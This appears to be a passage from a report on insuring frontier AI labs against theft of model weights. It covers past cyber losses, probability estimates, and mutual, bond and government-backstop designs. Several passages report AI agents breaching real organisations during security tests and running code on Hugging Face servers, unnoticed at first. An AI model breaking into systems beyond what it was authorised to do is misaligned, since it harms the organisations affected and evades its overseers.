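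On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, not an attack, grounded planes and closed businesses. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion (Fortune, 2024). That estimate excluded Microsoft, and Parametrix expected cyber policies to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, according to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*.

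CyberCube's estimate, the wider range in the table, covers standalone cyber policies worldwide and equals roughly 3% to 10% of a year's premiums. CyberCube thought the outage might be the largest insured loss in 20 years of such policies, yet it expected a loss of that size once every two to six years. Both can be true because the market has grown quickly, but insurers have therefore had little chance to test the models against real catastrophes.

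SolarWinds is the closest of the three to weight theft, because spies used a shared supplier to collect information quietly. The security-rating company Bitsight and the modelling firm Kovrr estimated the insured loss at $90 million, including the cost of breach response and investigation. Bloomberg Law's *Insurers’ Bill for SolarWinds Hack Estimated at Just $90 Million* (2021) says the loss was so low partly because many victims were federal agencies, which typically don't buy cyber insurance.

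The type of attack mattered too. In CRN's *SolarWinds Hack Could Cost Cyber Insurance Firms $90 Million*, the two firms explained that insurance catastrophes often begin with a disruption that then spreads. They did not expect the insured cost to change much even if investigators found more victims. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update stopped companies from working, but the SolarWinds spies had good reason to keep the computers running. Leung and colleagues call SolarWinds the closest comparison to the failure of a major AI model. If the failure interrupts customers' work, the CrowdStrike outage seems a better comparison.

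### Why are the scenario figures so much larger?

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled a cyberattack on a major financial payments system. Lloyd's put the global cost at $3.5 trillion over five years, a weighted average across three levels of severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack* gives a range of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. Lloyd's acknowledged that such attacks "have never been seen", according to The Record's *Lloyd’s of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

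The $3.5 trillion can't be meaningfully compared with NotPetya's insured loss, which is less than a thousandth as large, because the two figures measure different things. Insured loss is what insurers pay. Direct loss is what the affected companies lose, whether or not they have insurance. Economy-wide loss is the output lost across a whole economy, including at companies the attack never touched. Lloyd's uses separate models for lost output and insurers' losses.

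There is no fixed ratio between insured, direct and economy-wide losses. Insurers pay less than the direct loss because many victims have no cover, and those that do face retentions, waiting periods and limits. When the Lloyd's scenario came out, Carrier Management (2023) put the whole cyber insurance market at about $9.2 billion of premiums a year, so insurance would have covered only a small part of the scenario's cost. Economy-wide losses can be much larger than direct ones if customers and investors lose confidence, but they can also be smaller, because a passenger whose airline can't fly may buy a ticket from another.

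Even estimates for the same event may not be comparable. The $5.4 billion estimate for CrowdStrike covers only the largest American companies, while CyberCube's range covers cyber policies worldwide. Dividing CyberCube's range by the $5.4 billion would therefore overstate the share of losses that insurers paid.

The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 show how far economy-wide losses can exceed direct ones. Trout and colleagues cite estimates, in 2026 dollars, of $42 billion for property, $14 billion for loss of life and about $150 billion in total once lost output is included. Insurers added to the wider damage by withdrawing terrorism cover, which grounded airlines and halted building projects until the government intervened.

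Trout and colleagues fear a similar chain of events after an AI disaster. They suggest that about $100 billion of direct damage could, in the worst case, cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years, as insurers withdraw cover, companies stop adopting AI and investors flee. That figure is lost output, not a forecast of insurance claims. A government deciding whether to intervene should give more weight to the damage to the economy than to insured losses, which determine whether insurers survive.

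### How do insurers limit their exposure?

Insurers can use an event cap, which lowers the maximum payout for losses from an event that hits many companies at once, or a widespread-event exclusion, which leaves those losses uncovered. They can also limit their total exposure by refusing new business once too many of their customers depend on one supplier.

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 business customers, each with a $5 million limit, and 40% of them rely on the same AI model. If the model failed, the insurer could owe up to $4 billion. An event cap of $500,000 per customer would reduce this to $400 million, and an exclusion would reduce it to zero, but the customers would still suffer the same losses.

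Trout and colleagues say insurers currently manage accumulation from AI with low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and exclusions for events such as large outages at AI providers. They call both tools blunt but effective. Leung and colleagues expect more caps and exclusions for failures at AI providers. After the SolarWinds hack, some insurers added exclusions that named it, according to Insurance Insider's *Cyber insurers tighten underwriting as SolarWinds uncertainty reigns*. War exclusions, which insurers rewrote after NotPetya, also limit accumulation.

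All these measures depend on information that insurers often lack. Laux and colleagues point out that an outside scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but can't easily show what the company uses it for, and that answers to a questionnaire may soon be out of date. To apply an exclusion, an insurer also has to prove that the AI provider caused the loss. Trout and colleagues consider such an exclusion effectively unenforceable unless customers keep detailed logs.

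Exclusions for AI providers would do little to limit losses from a stolen model, because the thief's victims might not use AI. A capable model could also write different software for each victim, making hundreds of attacks by one gang look unrelated. Insurers and reinsurers might then disagree about how many events took place. If 500 attacks cost an insurer $2 million each, and its reinsurance pays for losses above $100 million per event, the reinsurer owes $900 million if the attacks count as one event but nothing if they count as 500. Trout and colleagues suggest that contracts should specify when several losses count as one event.

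### Is theft alone systemic?

If a thief copies the weights and does nothing else, the insurers' losses should be manageable. Several insurers may pay at once because they share the lab's tower, but each knows in advance the most it can owe. Even if thieves robbed all five labs in the earlier example, the insurers would owe $1.5 billion, the same as CyberCube's highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage. The industry survived that outage without difficulty, but a single insurer that covered all five labs might struggle.

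The main exception is if a lab that discovers an intruder shuts down its service while it investigates. Thousands of customers could then lose a tool they rely on, even though the thief only copied files. This would affect insurers much like an outage at a cloud company. Insurers would not pay for the shortest interruptions because of waiting periods, or for many of the others because of exclusions for outages at AI providers.

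Misuse is more likely to make a theft systemic, and it can do so without a single event that insurers would recognise as a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 2% yearly chance of a serious attack. It expects 20 claims a year, and in a normal year the number is rarely more than about nine above or below that. If criminals with a stolen model raise every firm's chance to 6%, the insurer should expect 60 claims, and selling more policies at the old price would increase its losses. Because cyber policies usually last a year, the insurer could raise its prices or reduce its cover at the next renewal, leaving firms to face the higher risk with more expensive insurance or none.

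## Can insurers estimate the chance and cost of a theft?

An insurer can adjust its prices at renewal only if it can tell that the risk has changed. It can compare thousands of past claims for ordinary cyberattacks, but only a couple of leaks and a few near misses for the theft of a frontier model.

### The public record

As of early December 2026, no lab appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The nearest cases are the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND cited, but both companies had already given copies to outsiders, which closed labs rarely do. The other known intrusions at frontier labs did not reach the weights.

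In April 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from an employee forum. BTW Media's *Hacker breaches OpenAI, steals internal AI technology details* reported that the hacker did not breach core systems, and that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. According to The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023*, executives did not announce the breach because the hacker had seen no information about customers or partners. The New York Times made it public the following year.

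Three years later, outsiders used a frontier model without permission. Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected companies and non-profits, reportedly because it is so good at exploiting software flaws. A worker at one of Anthropic's contractors found a way in and shared it with colleagues, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. They misused the model on Anthropic's own systems but did not steal its weights.

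Two more cases came to light in October 2026. In one, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's systems under Anthropic's programme for outside security researchers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reported Cathedral's account that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached source code or weights, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the findings and not disclosing all of its testing. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

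In the other case, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device behind a conference-room television. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

Rivals have had more success with distillation than with stealing weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies said that six Chinese firms had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation doesn't count as weight theft, and it may make weight theft a little less likely because those firms have less reason to risk a break-in.

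### What can 50 lab-years show?

Suppose frontier labs had operated for 50 lab-years without a theft, such as ten labs for five years each. If each lab has a yearly chance p of a theft, and lab-years are independent, the chance of seeing no thefts is (1 − p)^50. This equals 5% when p is about 5.8%. The 95% upper bound on p is therefore roughly 6%, because if the true chance were higher, 50 lab-years would pass without a theft less than one time in 20.

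The upper bound is a pessimistic figure rather than a best guess. A Bayesian estimate starts from an assumption about p, called a prior, and updates it with the record. With the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when little is known beforehand, the formula is:

**estimated yearly chance = (thefts + ½) / (lab-years + 1)**

With no thefts, this is 0.5/51, or about 1%. Another common prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives 1/52, or about 2%. With so little data, the choice of prior can double the estimate.

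If a theft uses up the whole $300 million of cover, the expected cost is $3 million a year at a 1% annual chance of theft and $18 million at 6%. The range rises quickly if the insurer counts one or both of the earlier leaks as thefts.

| Thefts in 50 lab-years | Jeffreys estimate | 95% upper bound | Expected cost ($ million a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 6% | 3–18 |
| 1 | 3% | 9% | 9–27 |
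| 2 | 5% | 12% | 15–36 |

The premium varies less than the expected cost of theft. If the insurers' capital still costs $24 million a year, the price before expenses ranges from $27 million to $42 million with no thefts on record. The chance of theft is six times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom, but the price is only about one and a half times as high. An insurer can therefore quote a price without knowing much about the risk, if the lab is willing to pay mainly for capital.

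More years without a theft would lower the upper bound only slowly. Five labs would have to go about 60 years without a theft, or 300 lab-years in total, before it fell to 1%.

### Why the true range is wider

The calculation includes only thefts that someone discovered and disclosed. In July 2026, Anthropic said that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reported that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic itself didn't notice the intrusions, which went back to April, until OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

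Frontier labs presumably watch their networks more closely than most companies, but they also miss warning signs. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A lab that finds an intruder may not disclose it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, called for stronger rules on sharing information about such incidents.

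If labs discover and disclose only one theft in four, the 1% estimate becomes 4% and the 6% upper bound becomes about 23%. Undiscovered thefts lead to no claims at first. But cover often depends on when the lab discovers a breach, so if better monitoring revealed several old thefts in one year, that year's insurers would have to pay for them.

The attackers are also changing. Most of the 50 lab-years would date from before AI agents could break in on their own. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so it would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. They conclude that insurers' statistical models will always lag behind and their past data will quickly lose its value.

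Labs and their models have changed as well. A state had little reason to spend $10 million stealing a model in 2021, but it may have good reason now. Meanwhile, OpenAI has added biometric checks to its offices and isolated sensitive information to protect its weights, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. Nobody knows whether the risk has risen or fallen overall.

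An insurer could use only recent years. If 10 of the 50 lab-years resemble the present, the Jeffreys estimate rises to 4.5% and the upper bound to 26%. The expected loss would then be $14 million to $78 million a year, assuming a theft uses up the full policy limit. These figures also treat each lab-year as independent, which isn't true if one spy agency or one faulty product threatens several labs at once.

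### How much would a theft cost?

Not every theft would use up the limit. When a criminal group stole the invented lab's model, the insurers paid $130 million under the narrow reading of the trade-secret exclusion. At the original 1% to 6% yearly chance of theft, the expected cost of such a payment is $1.3 million to $7.8 million a year. Insurers can estimate much of the $130 million fairly well, because ordinary breaches also lead to bills for investigators, lawyers and lawsuits over customer records.

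The lab's lost sales are harder to estimate, partly because models lose their lead quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, says that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, has a half-life of six to 12 months. If a stolen copy costs the lab $10 million of profit in the first month, and the monthly loss shrinks at the same rate as the model's lead, the total loss is about $92 million with a six-month half-life and $178 million with a 12-month one. If the thief waits a year before selling access, the first total falls by three-quarters and the second by half.

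PitchBook also notes that the cost of switching to another product does not fade in the same way. A bank that has built its software around a lab's coding tool may not leave for a cheap copy of the underlying model. That would reduce the lab's loss further, but neither the lab nor the insurer could measure in advance by how much. Standard cyber policies don't cover these lost sales, so the uncertainty matters most to an insurer that wants to offer new cover for them.

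The cost of misuse is the least certain part of the estimate. For the invented lab, a theft has a 5% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, but no data support that 5%. The expected social harm would be $10 million a year if the chance were 1%, and $200 million if it were 20%. The policy limit would keep the insurers' expected payment for these catastrophes between $60,000 and $1.2 million a year, so they could sell cover without determining how dangerous the stolen model would be.

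An insurer that wanted to settle this question would need to test the model. Pocock, of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, raised the difficulty of doing so in June 2026. Frontier models used to be open-source, open-weight, or proprietary with access for sale. Mythos began a fourth category, restricted distribution, in which the developer deliberately keeps the model from most outsiders, including the people insurers rely on to evaluate AI. Pocock argues that insurers can't assess the risk properly without knowing how models behave in practice.

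Insurers would find it hard to independently assess the models that would be most harmful if stolen, because labs restrict access to them. Some outside testing does happen, and Britain's AI Security Institute has evaluated Mythos's hacking abilities. But an insurer would have to rely on published results and on tests run by the lab that is buying the policy.

Past claims are little help in estimating losses from misuse because insurers often record AI losses as other kinds of claims. In November 2026 Allianz Commercial, which insures large companies, called reported AI losses "only the tip of the iceberg". *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many end up under cyber, directors' and officers', or product liability insurance, and that most insurers have no system for tracking them. Businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, yet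 it doesn't appear among the top 20 causes in claims data.

Allianz is building a system that sorts AI-related losses into four types: losses an AI system causes directly, losses from governance or legal problems with AI, losses from crime that AI makes worse, and losses that grow because a company relied too heavily on AI. An attack with a stolen model would belong to the third type, but the victim's insurer would probably record it as ransomware or fraud. Even if the insurer correctly recorded that AI was involved, that wouldn't identify which model the criminals had used or where they got it.

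### Have insurers managed with so little information before?

Insurers have often covered risks they understood poorly, and Trout looked at how well they priced four such risks. For cyber insurance, the evidence is mainly loss ratios, meaning claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% means they charged too little or received more claims than they expected.

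The American cyber insurance industry had a loss ratio of 32.4% in 2017, the year of NotPetya. Among insurers that write the largest and most complex policies, only about 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and those rarely went much above 130%. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout blames on the pandemic, and then returned to earlier levels. Trout concludes that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, with help from exclusions and low sublimits. However, the 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of NotPetya's insured losses fell on property policies.

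Covid-19 affected insurers very differently depending on whether they had thought about pandemics. Life insurers had models of epidemics and came through fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption cover because they had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts found that some of their policies did not exclude pandemics. Cyber insurers had not expected a disease to affect them either, but criminals exploited hurried moves to remote work.

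American insurers failed to estimate the risk of terrorism before September 2001, and typically included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month cost them $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars. Afterwards, Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay more than 275 times as much for each dollar of terrorism cover.

Nuclear power is Trout's best example of success. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that many insurers formed to cover reactors, inspects each site and adds surcharges for poor engineering. These surcharges correlate with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 reactor-years, and a 1992 review of accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

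That comparison may overstate the insurers' foresight, since a premium includes more than the expected loss. The invented lab has a 2% chance of theft, and its price before expenses is $30 million for $300 million of cover. Dividing the price by the cover would wrongly suggest that the insurers expected a theft every ten years, rather than every fifty. Unless the 1981 study removed the cost of capital, part of what looks like foresight could have been ordinary caution about a new risk.

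Trout concludes that insurers price recognised risks competently, even when the odds are very uncertain, but do badly with risks they never thought of. Anyone insuring a lab will recognise the risk that a frontier model could be stolen. An insurer of hospitals or water utilities may not, and could have to pay claims for attacks that used a stolen model without ever having considered the lab's security. Cyber insurers were in much the same position with Covid-19.

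### Can an insurer price one lab?

An insurer can be profitable overall and still misprice every customer. Suppose half its customers have a 1% yearly chance of a claim, half have a 3% chance, and it charges them all as if the chance were 2%. It collects the right total and has a healthy loss ratio, but the lower-risk customers pay twice as much as they should. Trout acknowledges that good results across the cyber market are weak evidence that insurers price individual companies accurately.

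An insurer that covered a single lab would learn little about the risk of theft, even from its own profits. A lab with a 2% yearly chance of theft has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, and a lab with a 6% yearly chance still has a 54% chance. An insurer that charged the second lab the price for the first would therefore probably still make a profit over the ten years.

The nuclear pool is better evidence that insurers can price individual sites, because its surcharges depend on inspections. But a reactor's machinery can stay much the same for decades, while a lab's models, staff and likely attackers can all change between annual inspections.

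The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to set AI companies' premiums crudely, using features such as size and sector. Trout replies that crude premiums can still keep an insurer solvent and discourage companies from expanding recklessly. An insurer can also refuse cover to a lab that lacks a particular protection, without knowing exactly how much the protection reduces the risk. These are good reasons to think insurers could offer this cover, but they don't show that the premium would be accurate for any one lab.

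### What could replace claims data?

The simplest substitute is to ask experts. RAND relied partly on interviews with national security experts to judge what different attackers could do, and an insurer could ask similar experts for the yearly chance of a theft. Suppose five of them answer 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. If a theft would cost the insurer the full $300 million limit, the expected yearly cost is $6 million using the median answer of 2%, or about $11 million using the average of 3.7%. Thefts are too rare, and too often secret, for the insurer to tell which expert deserves the most weight.

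A scenario model breaks the estimate into steps. For example, there might be a 50% chance each year that a capable group attacks the lab, a 20% chance that it gets in, and a 20% chance that it then copies the weights undisturbed. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of theft each year. Separating the steps makes each one easier to argue about, but the errors multiply too. If all three figures are half their true values, the true chance of theft is 16%, and if all three are double their true values, it is 0.25%.

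Penetration tests, in which a lab hires people to break into its systems, can replace some of those guesses with evidence. Cathedral's intrusion suggests that Anthropic's business software was easier to enter than the systems that hold its weights. But a test measures what happens once someone attacks, not how often anyone will. Testers also have less time and money than a state, and they can't bribe or threaten employees, so keeping them out is mainly evidence that a lab can stop amateurs and ordinary criminals. If they do get in, the result soon goes out of date, because the lab fixes the flaws they found.

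Trout and colleagues propose using AI systems' scores on performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data". This makes sense for mistakes by AI agents, their main subject, because an insurer can run an agent through thousands of tasks and count the failures. Such scores could also help estimate how much harm a stolen model might do, and help check whether a model still behaves normally after a suspected compromise, but they don't measure how well the lab guards the weights.

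Trout and colleagues also want insurers to share a database of incidents, and governments to require companies to disclose severe ones. Such a database would contain many more intrusions than thefts, but counting these near misses may do little to improve the estimate of theft risk. Suppose it held 40 serious intrusions from 50 lab-years, none of which reached the weights. The Jeffreys estimate of the chance that an intrusion ends in theft is 0.5/41, or 1.2%. With 0.8 intrusions per lab-year, the yearly chance of theft is again about 1%, with an upper bound of about 6%.

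Insurers could narrow that range only if labs reported how far each intruder got, such as whether they reached the servers that store the weights or only an employee's inbox. The number of intrusions would be more useful as an early warning. If it doubled from 40 to 80 over the next 50 lab-years, insurers could be confident that attacks had become more common, but the yearly chance of theft could double from 1% to 2% without a single theft occurring in that time.

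## Could a mutual, a bond or a government guarantee carry the risk?

Ordinary insurers will probably never offer one lab more than about $20 billion of cover, and they now offer far less. Money for a larger loss has to come from the lab itself, its rivals, bond investors or taxpayers. Each source makes some insurability criteria easier to meet, but most arrangements still need someone to establish that a theft took place.

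### Captives

A captive is an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks. Businesses form captives when ordinary cover is scarce or expensive, and captives can have tax advantages over putting money aside. The US Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, 2026) cites an industry count of 3,466 captives based in the United States in 2024. Google and Microsoft already use them, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

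The lab pays premiums to the captive, which pays claims under a policy the lab has largely designed, so the policy could cover losses that standard policies leave out, such as sales lost to cheap copies. No outsider has to agree with the lab about the chance of a theft, so it matters less whether anyone can assess it. The lab is also unlikely to argue with its own subsidiary about whether someone took the weights.

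However, the captive can pay only what the lab has put into it. If the invented lab paid in $30 million a year, about what ordinary cover would cost it before expenses, the captive would need ten years to collect $300 million. The chance of a theft in that time is 18%. Reinsurance could cover the shortfall, but a reinsurer would ask the same questions about security as any other insurer.

A captive is still better for victims than a vague plan to pay them with investors' money, because a separate company holds the funds and state regulators supervise it. The captive probably does little for security. Trout argues that a captive that insures only its parent isn't independent enough to restrain it.

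### Mutuals

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Trout and colleagues suggest one for frontier labs, modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by American nuclear operators. The labs would pay premiums based on their risk, and the mutual would return any surplus to them, making the premiums more affordable. The mutual could also draw on its members' engineers to assess the risk, which an outside insurer would struggle to do.

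Suppose five labs like the invented one form a mutual that gives each of them $2 billion of cover. If every theft uses up the full $2 billion, each lab would need to pay $40 million a year to cover expected losses. One theft would cost as much as ten years of premiums from all five. Unless the labs built up a large reserve first, they would have to agree in advance to pay more after a loss, up to $400 million each.

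A mutual of five labs works if thieves steal from one of them, but if spies steal from all five in the same year, the mutual owes $10 billion and each lab in effect pays for its own loss. Joining a mutual doesn't make the labs' losses independent, and its members are all in the same business and attract the same spies.

A mutual also requires rivals to trust one another with their security. Trout suggests that labs could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do in their industry. But an engineer who inspects a competitor's servers may learn about its models as well as its security, and will eventually return to their own lab. Permanent inspectors who share only a grade with the other members would be safer. Even then, an intelligence agency would want to steal the mutual's files, because they would describe the weaknesses of every leading lab.

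Labs have good reasons to cooperate and agree on minimum security standards. A cheap copy of one lab's model takes customers from all of them, and a catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation. Peer pressure could also be strong if each lab had to help pay for the others' mistakes. But labs might still hide recent break-ins from one another.

Federal antitrust law may not be a major obstacle to a mutual in the United States. According to Trout, the McCarran–Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of that law unless they organise a boycott. The mutual therefore couldn't arbitrarily refuse to admit a lab. It could charge a careless lab more, but the other members would have to agree on how careless the lab was.

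### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond moves a risk from an insurer or a company to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how one could work for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets. The lab pays them a yearly return (the coupon). If the event described in the bond happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors get their money back when the bond ends.

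Investors in the bonds can't lose more than they put in. Their money is set aside in advance, so a payout doesn't depend on an insurer's finances, but this also makes the bonds expensive. The AI Frontiers proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for the uncertainty, for a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

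The invented lab would pay $30 million to $42 million a year for its own $300 million of cover. The low end equals the earlier price of ordinary cover before expenses, because that example also assumed that insurers held the full $300 million in reserve. Trout and colleagues estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

The proposal includes three possible triggers for a bond payout. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay when a measurable event happens, which is fast but requires a good definition of the event. It could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about which lab was responsible but gives each lab less reason to take care.

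Secret theft causes problems for all three. If spies copy the weights during a three-year bond and the lab finds out in the fourth year, the investors may already have their money back. A court-based trigger might then require years of litigation. With a trigger based on industry losses, someone would have to link the losses to AI, which insurers already struggle to do with ordinary claims.

Investors might still buy a bond that covers state attacks if the coupon is high enough. They already buy bonds that cover cyberattacks. But unlike a hurricane, a state can choose the weakest lab and when to attack it. It might strike during an international crisis, when investors' shares are also falling. AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but this would reduce their return. If they instead insisted on excluding state attacks, the bond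 would not cover the thieves a lab is least able to stop.

Supporters also hope the bonds would reveal information, because if investors refused to buy at plausible prices, the risk of a catastrophe might be higher than labs or regulators had assumed. This is a weak inference, because investors might also refuse if they didn't understand the trigger or already owned too many AI shares.

Even a successful sale would be hard to interpret. Suppose a bond pays 12%. If investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, that coupon implies an expected loss of 4% a year. If they want six times the expected loss, it implies about 1.7%. An outsider who saw only the coupon couldn't tell whether it was high because the lab was risky or because investors wanted a large extra return for taking the risk. Trout and colleagues are also doubtful, because labs know far more than the market does and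 someone would still have to assess the risk before the sale.

The AI Frontiers proposal would address this by tying part of each lab's coupon to an independent safety index, which could reward better security. But if a formula sets that part of the coupon, it adds no information beyond the index.

### Cover that pays a fixed sum

An insurer can also agree to pay a fixed sum if a defined event happens, however much the policyholder loses. Trout and colleagues call this index insurance when the event is a measurement, such as rainfall, crossing a threshold. The policyholder bears basis risk, the chance that the payment doesn't match the loss. A farmer whose crops die in a drought might get nothing because it rained at the weather station.

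A policy that paid a fixed sum for model theft would avoid the dispute over what the weights are worth. It could pay $100 million if an independent investigator confirmed that a complete copy had left the lab's network. The lab wouldn't have to prove how many customers it had lost, and the insurer would know in advance what a claim would cost. The lab, a mutual or anyone else who wanted the protection could pay the premium. The lab or the victims would bear any loss above the fixed sum.

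The trigger is easy to verify if a gang posts the weights online, since the lab can compare them with its own copy. It is much harder to verify if an intelligence agency keeps the weights on its own machines. Network records might show that terabytes of data left the building but not what the data was, and a skilled intruder might delete those records. If the yearly chance of theft were 2% and investigators could confirm only half of all thefts, the expected payment on a $100 million policy would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million, but the lab would have no protection against the thefts they couldn't confirm.

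Fixed payments usually reduce moral hazard, because policyholders can't increase them by letting losses grow. But as with cover for an agreed value, the lab could profit from a theft. If the policy paid $100 million and the theft cost the lab only $20 million, the lab would gain $80 million, and it controls much of the evidence. A smaller payment would reduce the temptation to profit this way and could still give the lab a reason to look for intruders. But if announcing a theft would cost the lab more than the policy paid, it might prefer to keep the theft secret.

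### The nuclear scheme

Most proposals for a government layer borrow from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. American utilities had largely refused to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. Under the act, insurers formed American Nuclear Insurers to provide the cover, and the government agreed to back them.

Trout and colleagues describe three layers of liability coverage for a nuclear accident. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers losses above that. Operators pay their shares of the $13 billion only after an accident, so investors don't have to lock up that much capital in advance.

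Suppose five frontier labs had the same scheme, thieves used the invented lab's model to cause the $50 billion catastrophe described earlier, and a court held the lab liable for $25 billion. Insurers would pay $500 million, the labs $13 billion and the government $11.5 billion. Victims would collect the full $25 billion, compared with at most $5.3 billion without the scheme. The other $25 billion of harm would remain uncompensated.

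If the five labs split the industry's layer equally, each would pay $2.6 billion. The robbed lab had $5 billion of assets and would have lost all of it in a bankruptcy, so the scheme would roughly halve what its owners stood to lose, creating a serious moral hazard. But the other four labs would owe a total of $10.4 billion, so they would have a strong reason to insist on inspections. The scheme could improve security only if they had the right to inspect and used it.

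There is some evidence that this can work. Trout credits insurers with helping to make American reactors safer, and the government has earned a modest net profit from the scheme. But a nuclear accident is hard to hide, and it is usually clear which reactor caused it. People harmed by a stolen model may be unable to show where the model came from.

### The terrorism programme

The US government created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover. The program requires insurers to offer this cover in many kinds of commercial policy, though customers may refuse it. In return, the government shares the cost of a large attack.

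According to the Federal Insurance Office, the government shares insurers' losses only if the Treasury Secretary certifies the attack as terrorism and insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it earned from eligible policies in the previous year. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's losses above that. Neither insurers nor the government pay for total losses above $100 billion in a year.

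Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and owes $700 million after a certified attack. It pays the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million, for a total of $300 million. The government pays the other $400 million. If industry losses are low enough, the Treasury must later recover 140% of its payments, or $560 million in this case, through surcharges on commercial policies. Customers who had refused terrorism cover would also pay the surcharge.

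Trout and colleagues cite evidence of moral hazard and call the programme a "straight subsidy". "Straight" is an overstatement, because later surcharges may repay taxpayers. But the government charges nothing upfront for its guarantee, and the surcharges don't depend on how careful anyone was. The Federal Insurance Office considers the programme generally effective at its main purpose of keeping terrorism cover available and affordable.

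The programme would almost never help after a weight theft. An act can be certified only if it is violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, causes damage in the United States, and is part of an effort to coerce the population or influence the government. Spies who copy a file are not trying to coerce anyone. If terrorists later used the stolen model to attack a water system, that attack might qualify, but an attack by a gang that only wanted a ransom probably would not.

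Certification also doesn't extend what a policy covers. The government reimburses insurers for claims they must pay, and a standard cyber policy doesn't cover the value of stolen weights. The programme excludes professional liability insurance, which some insurers use to provide cyber cover.

### Is a US cyber guarantee likely?

The Treasury and the cybersecurity agency CISA began studying a separate guarantee for cyber catastrophes in June 2022. Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023) reported the Treasury's "tentative conclusion" that any guarantee would focus on catastrophic risk. By 2024 the two agencies were considering what form it might take, according to a presentation by the Federal Insurance Office (2024).

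Opinion was still divided in 2026 over federal reinsurance for cyber risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2026), a think tank, urged the Treasury to recommend a standalone federal reinsurance programme to Congress. The broker Marsh told the Treasury that insurance covers only 1% of economic losses from cyberattacks. State insurance regulators replied that cyber cover, unlike terrorism cover after 2001, had not become widely unavailable. In its June report, the Treasury described both views and promised further monitoring.

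Congress has focused on the existing programme, which expires at the end of 2027. A House bill would extend it for seven years and set deadlines for certifying an attack. Hermann reports in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* that a committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the government's share from 80% to 70%. Hermann also describes a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that many cyberattacks may not meet the certification test. The office suggested that a cyber guarantee might need its own programme, with clearer triggers and security requirements to limit moral hazard.

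By September 2026, these efforts had not produced a separate cyber guarantee. FDD's version might not help a lab whose model was stolen much, because it would focus on risks that insurers already cover.

### Should labs have to buy cover?

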